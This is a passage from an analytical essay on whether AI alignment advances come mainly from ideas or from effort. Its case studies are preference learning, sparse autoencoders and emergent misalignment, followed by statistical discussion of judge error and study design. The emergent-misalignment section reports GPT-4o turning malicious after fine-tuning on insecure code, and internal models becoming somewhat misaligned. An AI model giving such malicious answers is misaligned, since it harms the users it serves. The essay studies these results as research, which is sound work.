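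Their estimates grew closer once they agreed on what to count as investment. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, while Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT was closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

Christiano had also objected that if ChatGPT deserved so much credit, the credit for all such causes would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He later partly withdrew this objection because the variances of independent causes add up, not their typical effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each typically move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

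I would call the test of rivals undecided for InstructGPT. Everyone could read the 2017 paper, so the dispute is whether anyone outside OpenAI's circle would soon have realized that the method was worth building into a product.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model produces long lists of numbers called activations as it processes text. These are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In September 2022, researchers at Anthropic used very small networks to show how this can happen when a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

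A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It converts a list of activations x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from f. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ |fᵢ|,

where x̂ is the reconstruction and α sets the penalty for using many entries at once. If this works, each entry, or *feature*, represents one thing that a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic.

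The technique is a form of dictionary learning. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a similar approach to explain how cells in the visual part of the brain respond to images. In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Olshausen and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the type of network behind modern language models. Lee Sharkey and colleagues posted early sparse autoencoder results on an online forum in December 2022. Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and others released a paper on small language models in September 2023, and Anthropic published its own study about three weeks later.

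The two groups were so close together that neither was essential. They weren't fully independent, because both were following up Anthropic's 2022 work, which had suggested looking for a hidden set of features larger than the number of neurons. Once that suggestion was public, the remaining work was mostly implementation, so the rivals method classifies this advance as effort.

The delay suggests the opposite. Small language models were freely available by 2019, and a single graphics chip is enough to train a sparse autoencoder on such a model. Researchers could probably have done the work four years earlier, but they seem to have lacked a reason to expect that an old method would help until the 2022 work gave them one. The advance therefore counts as an idea, although some of the delay was due to a lack of attention, since Yun and colleagues had already come close in 2021.

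The ancestry method classifies this advance as effort, because the technique and its use on language models had both already been published. The participants' accounts point to an idea. Anthropic's researchers had first tried to design models whose neurons would each have one meaning, and concluded that this wouldn't be enough. When they published their results in October 2023, the company said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science, which implies that the main obstacle had been scientific until then.

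Repeating the result took few resources. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, published an open-source version within three weeks of Anthropic's study. But the resources used in the original work aren't public, and either Anthropic's insight or its months of testing different settings could have made the replication easier. It's therefore unclear whether to attribute the advance to an idea or to scaled effort.

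Three companies then scaled up the published method within a year. In May 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, over 8,000 times as many as in the one it had studied most closely in 2023. OpenAI reported one with 16 million features on GPT-4 in June. That summer Google DeepMind released more than 400 autoencoders for its Gemma models, a project that used over a fifth as much computing as the training of GPT-3. Anyone repeating the work would need most of the same resources again. All five tests point to effort as the source of this advance.

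It is less clear what the effort achieved. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than much simpler classifiers at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and lowered the priority of this research. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues had also found no consistent advantage over simple methods. But the autoencoders have had some successes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used them to find features inside a model that influence whether it becomes broadly misaligned.

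These doubts affect the classification, because an advance has to change what a field knows or can do. Sparse autoencoders did change what researchers could see inside a model. But if the advance was supposed to be a better way of detecting dangerous behaviour, it may not have happened yet. In that case, Anthropic's engineers removed the obstacle they had identified, but something else was also missing.

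### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit, reported that GPT-4o began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions after they trained it to write insecure code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the researchers used 6,000 examples, none of which indicated that the code was insecure. The trained model gave misaligned answers to a selection of questions 20% of the time, and to a larger set 5.9% of the time. The original model almost never did.

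Betley explains in *Finding Emergent Misalignment* that the team was "very lucky". In autumn 2024 they had submitted a paper on whether models can describe behaviours they have learned, and they decided to strengthen it with more experiments. For one of these, Betley cleaned up a dataset of insecure code and retried a training run that OpenAI's automatic checks had rejected. He then asked the trained model how aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself surprisingly low. His wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe. It refused, but when they asked for its thoughts about humans and AIs, one of its answers was clearly misaligned.

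The discovery could easily have been missed at several points. With 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, the effect is very weak. The experiment was about code, and Betley doesn't know why he asked about human values. In the published version, the question about humans and AIs gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have had about a 40% chance of seeing at least one.

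There is good evidence that other researchers weren't about to predict the result. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knows of no theory that predicted it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* adds that experts failed to predict it in a preregistered survey. The effect is also easy to overlook. Evans says Anthropic trained models for internal testing to answer every request, including harmful ones, and hadn't realised that they were also somewhat misaligned in other ways. Judged by how close rivals were to the result, this advance is therefore classified as an idea.

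The advance's ancestry also suggests that it came from an idea. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work from 2023 and 2024 in which a little extra training made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Those researchers had used similar methods, but refusing less often is different from volunteering malicious advice.

The delay depends on when the discovery became feasible. OpenAI first let customers train GPT-4o in August 2024, only months before Betley's experiment. Customers could train GPT-3.5 Turbo a year earlier, and it shows a weaker version of the effect. Other researchers have since found that examples of bad medical advice misalign much smaller models, so the effect may have been findable even earlier. But *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) reports a stronger effect in the newer GPT-4.1, so the discovery was probably getting easier. The verdict is undecided until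 someone narrows down the date, which could be done by training older models on the medical examples.

I would call Betley's account undecided too. If someone had told the team what to train and what to ask, they could have finished in days, which suggests that they lacked an idea. But they found it by running one more experiment, and more researchers running more experiments might have found it sooner.

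Repeating the experiment was cheap. For *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, a one-week course project, Tennant, Timm and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the same code and got misaligned answers about 6% of the time. They also trained Llama, a much smaller model, which became only slightly misaligned after training on the code but much more so after training on dangerous medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) describes producing the effect in a model with 32 billion parameters by adjusting just one of its layers. The original experiment was also cheap, so we learn little from comparing the two costs. But many research groups could have afforded it in 2024, so money and computing did not hold it back, and the advance is classified as an idea.

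Later replications have had less consistent results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models with the insecure code and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the effect appeared but depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. For instance, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, largely because their answers differed in length from the bad ones.

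*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* nevertheless calls the effect robust across model families and sizes. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of examples, since insecure code has little effect on small models. Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand why it is harmful to slip a flaw into code for a user who probably won't notice.

### The verdicts

The table treats the 2017 paper and InstructGPT separately, and likewise the first sparse autoencoders for language models and the large ones of 2024.

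| Test | Human preferences, 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Sparse autoencoders, 2023 | Large autoencoders, 2024 | Emergent misalignment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival discoverers** | Undecided | Undecided | Effort | Effort | Idea |
| **Delay** | Effort | Effort | Idea | Effort | Undecided |
| **Citation ancestry** | Effort | Effort | Effort | Effort | Idea |
| **Participants' accounts** | Idea | Effort | Idea | Effort | Undecided |
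| **Cost of repetition** | Undecided | Effort | Undecided | Effort | Idea |

Tracing a technique's ancestry and asking the participants lead to conflicting classifications of both the 2017 paper and the first sparse autoencoders, for much the same reason. In each case the technique had already been published, but hardly anyone expected it to work on the new problem, and tracing ancestry doesn't capture that doubt. If an idea is whatever someone would have to tell a competent researcher, then "this old method works here and needs few resources" should count as one. I therefore trust the participants more in these two cases, although people who succeed may exaggerate how sceptical everyone else was.

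The rivals and delay methods give conflicting verdicts on sparse autoencoders because they cover different periods. The delay began in 2019, when nobody had a good reason to try sparse autoencoders. The two groups began racing after September 2022, by which time Anthropic had given everyone a reason. Both verdicts can be right if the field lacked ideas in the first period and work in the second.

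Counting the verdicts in a column is a poor way to settle such conflicts, because the tests share evidence and some verdicts are much better supported than others. For example, the expert survey on emergent misalignment is stronger evidence than a guess about when small language models became good enough for sparse autoencoders.

### Moving the boundary

If we treat InstructGPT rather than the 2017 paper as the end of the advance, and count only what happened between them, the participants' verdict changes from idea to effort. In 2016, researchers doubted that human feedback was affordable. By 2018, they knew it was, and OpenAI needed software, contractors and a better language model.

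No method classifies InstructGPT or the large autoencoders as an idea, partly because both columns begin after someone had published the main idea. As with the light bulb, an earlier start gives the idea a larger role. If the first advance runs from 2011 to 2017, it includes the 2012 papers that introduced the basic approach, and the ancestry verdict changes from effort to idea. If it runs from 2011 to 2022, it includes both the idea and the scaling, and neither alone would have been enough. The 2017 prototype had the method but only a weak language model, and it wasn't worth continuing. GPT-3 was a strong model without the method, and contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Much of the gain therefore came from having both, like the 60 joint points in the worked example.

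The classification also depends on how we define the advance. For emergent misalignment, the evidence for an idea is about noticing the effect. If the advance is knowing which models and training data produce the effect, much of the work came after it was noticed. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* suggests trying other training data, models and ways of asking the questions, which many people can do at once. By that definition, effort would account for much more of the advance.

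The choice of start date is less arbitrary for a funder, because the useful date is when the funding decision is made. At the start of 2017, the best way to advance learning from human preferences was probably to pay for a cheap test of something most researchers thought impractical. A year later, the money would have been better spent on more engineers, since the language model version took about two and a half times as long as Christiano had scheduled. But there was a limit to how much earlier they could have produced InstructGPT, because it also needed a model like GPT-3.

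## How much can so few alignment advances tell us?

Learning from human preferences, sparse autoencoders and emergent misalignment are three advances, or five if we count the scaled-up versions separately. That is too few to show whether alignment research in general depends more on ideas or on effort. A longer list would help, but even 20 well-chosen advances would be compatible with very different answers, and the way they were chosen could bias the result.

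### What would go on the list?

There is no agreed list of alignment advances, so anyone compiling one would probably start from reviews of the field. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, an annual survey by the consultancy Arb Research, lists about 800 links, mostly to papers and blog posts, under about 70 research agendas. These agendas are loose groups of projects with similar methods, aims or leaders.

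The total depends heavily on how hard people look. The 2024 survey had only about 300 links. Arb Research estimates the field grows by about 20% a year, which would account for about 60 of the 500 extra links. Much of the rest presumably came from a more thorough search.

It also depends on what counts as one entry. Five of the survey's agendas on evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, contain 69 papers in total. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers system evaluations in a single section of its chapter on risk assessment. Similar work could therefore count as one entry, five or 69. Exclusion rules matter just as much. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) collected 172 papers, and its second set of screening criteria cut these to 85.

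Most of these papers are not advances, since few papers change what a field knows or can do. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a LessWrong essay, comes closer to what we need because it lists what its author considers real progress. But one entry, "Interpretability", covers sparse autoencoders and several other techniques, and emergent misalignment appears under both "Interpretability" and "Personas".

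The author also separates "hard-won" advances from three that seemed too lucky or too easy to be much evidence of progress. One of the three is getting models to confess to bad behaviour, which needed only a little extra training. The separation makes sense for judging how hard alignment is, but it would distort a count of how many advances came from ideas and how many from effort, because it leaves out those that took little work once somebody had the idea.

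Merging or splitting entries can change the share of advances attributed to ideas, as well as the total. Suppose a list has 20 advances, and the field mainly lacked an idea for 12 of them and mainly lacked effort for the other 8, so 60% are idea-driven. Effort often produces a series of steps, such as the large autoencoders that three companies trained in 2024. If we split each of the 8 effort-driven advances into three steps, only 12 of 36 entries, or 33%, are idea-driven, although the research is the same.

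### Twelve out of twenty

Even if everyone accepted the original list, and the 20 advances were a random sample from a much larger number, the 60% could be well off by chance. A standard way to work out how far off is the Wilson interval,

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of advances, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 out of 20, it runs from 39% to 78%, so we couldn't tell whether most advances were idea-driven or effort-driven.

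A funder wants to know about future alignment advances, and the 20 past ones are a small sample of what this kind of research tends to produce. That is true even if the 20 are all the alignment advances so far, although there would then be no sampling error in describing the past.

The interval also assumes that the judges classified every advance correctly. Suppose instead that they are right three times in four about both kinds. If 14 of the 20 advances are really idea-driven, the judges will recognise 10.5 of them on average. They will also mistake 1.5 of the other 6 for idea-driven ones, which brings the count to 12. An observed share of 60% therefore suggests a true share of 70%. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

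true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Sensitivity* is the proportion of idea-driven advances that the judges call idea-driven, and *specificity* is the proportion of effort-driven advances that they call effort-driven. With both at 0.75, the true share is 0.35 / 0.5, or 70%. Applying the formula to the ends of the Wilson interval gives 27% and 106%, but a share can't exceed 100%, so the corrected interval is 27% to 100%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate is negative whenever the observed share is lower than the false positive rate, which is 25% here.

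Correcting for judges who are right three times in four means dividing by 0.5, which doubles the width of the interval. Getting back to the original width takes about four times as many cases. A margin of 10 percentage points either way would require about 92 advances with perfect judges, but about 370 with these judges. Project Hindsight spent roughly three weeks on each event. At that pace, studying 370 advances would take about 21 person-years, and alignment may not have that many to study.

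All of this treats the judges' error rates as known, and that assumption can make a large difference. In a 2020 survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, 1.5% of people tested positive. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) gives a 95% interval of 1.1% to 2.0% if we ignore the test's errors. One method that accounts for the errors, and for uncertainty about their rates, gives 0.2% to 3.5%.

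Judges may also misclassify one kind of advance more often than the other, because they can credit ideas too often if they overlook failed attempts, or effort too often if old ideas now seem obvious. In each row of the table, the judges classify 12 of the 20 advances as idea-driven, and their accuracy rates for the two kinds average 75%.

| Judges' main mistake | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share of idea-driven advances |
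|---|---|---|---|
| **Overlooking failed attempts** | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| **Both mistakes equally** | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| **Finding old ideas obvious** | 60% | 90% | 100% |

So the same 12 out of 20 could mean that most of the advances came from effort or that all of them came from ideas. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) points out that it can be better to spend more on checking a test than on testing more people. For alignment, that would mean measuring the judges' errors before adding more advances to the list.

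But this requires some cases where we already know the right answer. Laboratories can try an antibody test on blood from people who definitely had the disease. Researchers who use a language model to grade answers can have people grade a sample of the same answers, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. For alignment advances, we know the causes only through someone's judgment, so the 75% in this example is a guess.

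### What a longer list would not fix

Advances from the same people or laboratory are not independent. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike worked on both the 2017 paper on human preferences and InstructGPT. If their group was unusually good at scaling things up, both advances are evidence about that group rather than about the field.

If five laboratories had each produced four of the advances, and verdicts within a laboratory had a correlation of 0.3, the 20 advances would carry only as much information as about 10.5 independent ones (20 / (1 + 3 × 0.3)). The Wilson interval would widen to 32–83%, or to 14–100% after correcting for the judges' errors.

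*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes one way to allow for this kind of dependence. The researchers calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random from their sample of 82, instead of individual comparisons between reviews. We could draw whole laboratories in the same way, but the method is unreliable with only five.

Fame is a separate problem, because people compile lists from what they have heard of. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) started from four "seed" papers, chosen using judgment and a threshold of 1,000 citations. That was reasonable for describing the dominant way of thinking about values in AI research, but all four papers belong to the same line of work on training models with human preferences, and two of them are the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper. Less famous areas get less coverage even when the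 compiler tries to be comprehensive. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* warns that it is probably biased towards the areas its author knows best.

If a striking idea is more memorable than a year of careful engineering, a list of famous advances will include too many idea-driven ones. Suppose a field has made 100 advances, 40 driven by ideas and 60 by effort. Someone who has heard of 30% of the idea-driven advances and 13% of the effort-driven ones will list 12 of the former and about 8 of the latter. About 60% of the listed advances will then be idea-driven, when the true share is 40%. Studying ten times as many advances with the same bias would produce the same error.

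Failures are even less likely to make the list. Arb Research keeps a "Graveyard" of inactive agendas, which is more than most reviews do. But it uses only public information, and says that it mostly captures work that people can already write papers about. A project that two people abandoned after three months usually leaves no public record.

This matters because a funder has to choose between projects before knowing which will succeed. If the 12 idea-driven advances came from 600 attempts to do something new, and the 8 effort-driven ones from 40 attempts to scale up something known, the success rates would be 2% and 20%. A funder who saw only the successes might favor new ideas, but after seeing all 640 projects would want to know whether a new idea was worth ten times as much when it worked, or cost a tenth as much to try.

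### Do experts agree?

Without known answers, we can instead check whether experts agree with one another. The nearest evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether AI models can tell good proposals for safety research from worse ones. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

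The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, each labeled with the one an expert preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match these labels 77% of the time. They based this estimate on 85 of the pairs, comparing each label with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the expert who chose the label. Fable 5, the best AI model they tested, matched the labels 60% of the time.

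The 77% figure is about which proposal is better, not what caused an advance. Judging what caused an advance might be easier, because the project is finished and there are records to consult, or harder, because the judge has to imagine what would have happened without the idea. Nobody seems to have measured how often alignment researchers agree on these causes.

Some of the 77% also comes from leaving out the difficult cases. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments experts reported strong confidence in. Among proposals answering the same question, agreement rose to 83% when they also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, but this left only 18 of 58 pairs. A filter that strict would cut a list of 20 advances to about six and would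 probably remove the ones people most disagree about, such as the first sparse autoencoders.

More time might have helped. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Judging by the discussions, more time could have removed some disagreements, because in 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. But careful reading won't settle the 23% of cases where the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% where they disagreed about how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality.

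Raw agreement also includes agreement by luck. *Cohen's kappa* removes it with the formula

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement we would expect by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. When judges choose between two proposals in no particular order, they should agree by chance about half the time. An agreement of 77% then gives a kappa of 0.54, and the original 53% gives 0.06.

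Chance agreement could be much higher when judges classify advances. If two judges each call 80% of advances idea-driven, they will agree by chance 68% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An agreement of 77% would then give a kappa of only 0.28. Reporting only the 77% would make the judges look much more reliable than they were.

Even a high kappa wouldn't show that the judges were right. Two judges who are each right three times in four, and make their mistakes independently, will agree 62.5% of the time. If they make all the same mistakes, they will always agree and still be wrong about a quarter of the advances. Shared mistakes are likely here, since all the judges know how the research turned out and many have read the same accounts of it. We therefore can't use their agreement to estimate the sensitivity and specificity used in the correction.

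### A better study

In a better study, the researchers would finalize their list of advances before classifying any of them. They would publish rules for where to look, what counts as one advance, and when each advance starts and ends. If there were too many to examine, they would choose some at random, perhaps limiting how many could come from one laboratory.

Ideally, the list would consist of projects recorded at the start, so that it included the failures. Baig and colleagues used such a list for a different purpose, generating their proposals from 93 that researchers at Anthropic and two other organisations had written for four-month fellowships. Someone could follow every project on such a list, record what it lacked when it stalled, and see which ones succeeded. But few four-month projects lead to an advance. If one in twenty did, 93 projects would produce about five, so the study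 would need many years of fellowships or a much looser definition of an advance.

Several judges should score each case without seeing one another's scores or the researchers' names. The outcome should also be hidden unless the project is already famous. If five judges were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority verdict would be right about 90% of the time. If they judged 12 of 20 cases to be idea-driven, the corrected interval would be 36% to 85%, compared with 27% to 100% for a single judge. A majority vote would not correct mistakes that all five share, so it would help to include some judges from outside alignment and others who doubt the advances were important.

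The judges could discuss their scores afterwards, as in TASTE, to catch misreadings and missing facts. The study should publish the scores from before and after the discussion. If judges still disagree when they have the same facts, their disagreement is a finding about the advance that a forced consensus would hide.

Graded scores would also be more informative than two classes. A judge could estimate how long a three-year project would have taken if somebody had explained the idea on the first day, and how long with twice as many researchers. Estimates of one year with the idea and two and a half years with the extra researchers would suggest that the idea was scarce and that extra labour would have helped only a little. If the second estimate were one and a half years instead, both would have helped a lot, which a choice between "idea" and "effort" can't express. Weighted kappa, which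 penalises large disagreements more than near misses, can measure agreement between such scores.

The remaining problem is to find out how often the judges are wrong. Experimenters could test them on research by AI agents, which they can rerun with and without a particular idea, or with more and less computing power, to see what difference each makes. The judges would read an account of the original run and estimate those differences, and the experimenters could then compare the estimates with the results.

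This would give measured error rates instead of guesses, but only for that kind of research. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several AI models without justification, because an LLM judge may make different mistakes about each. Human judges probably also make different mistakes about different kinds of research. Someone who can explain a two-day search by nine agents from a complete log may do much worse on a five-year project whose early failures nobody wrote down.
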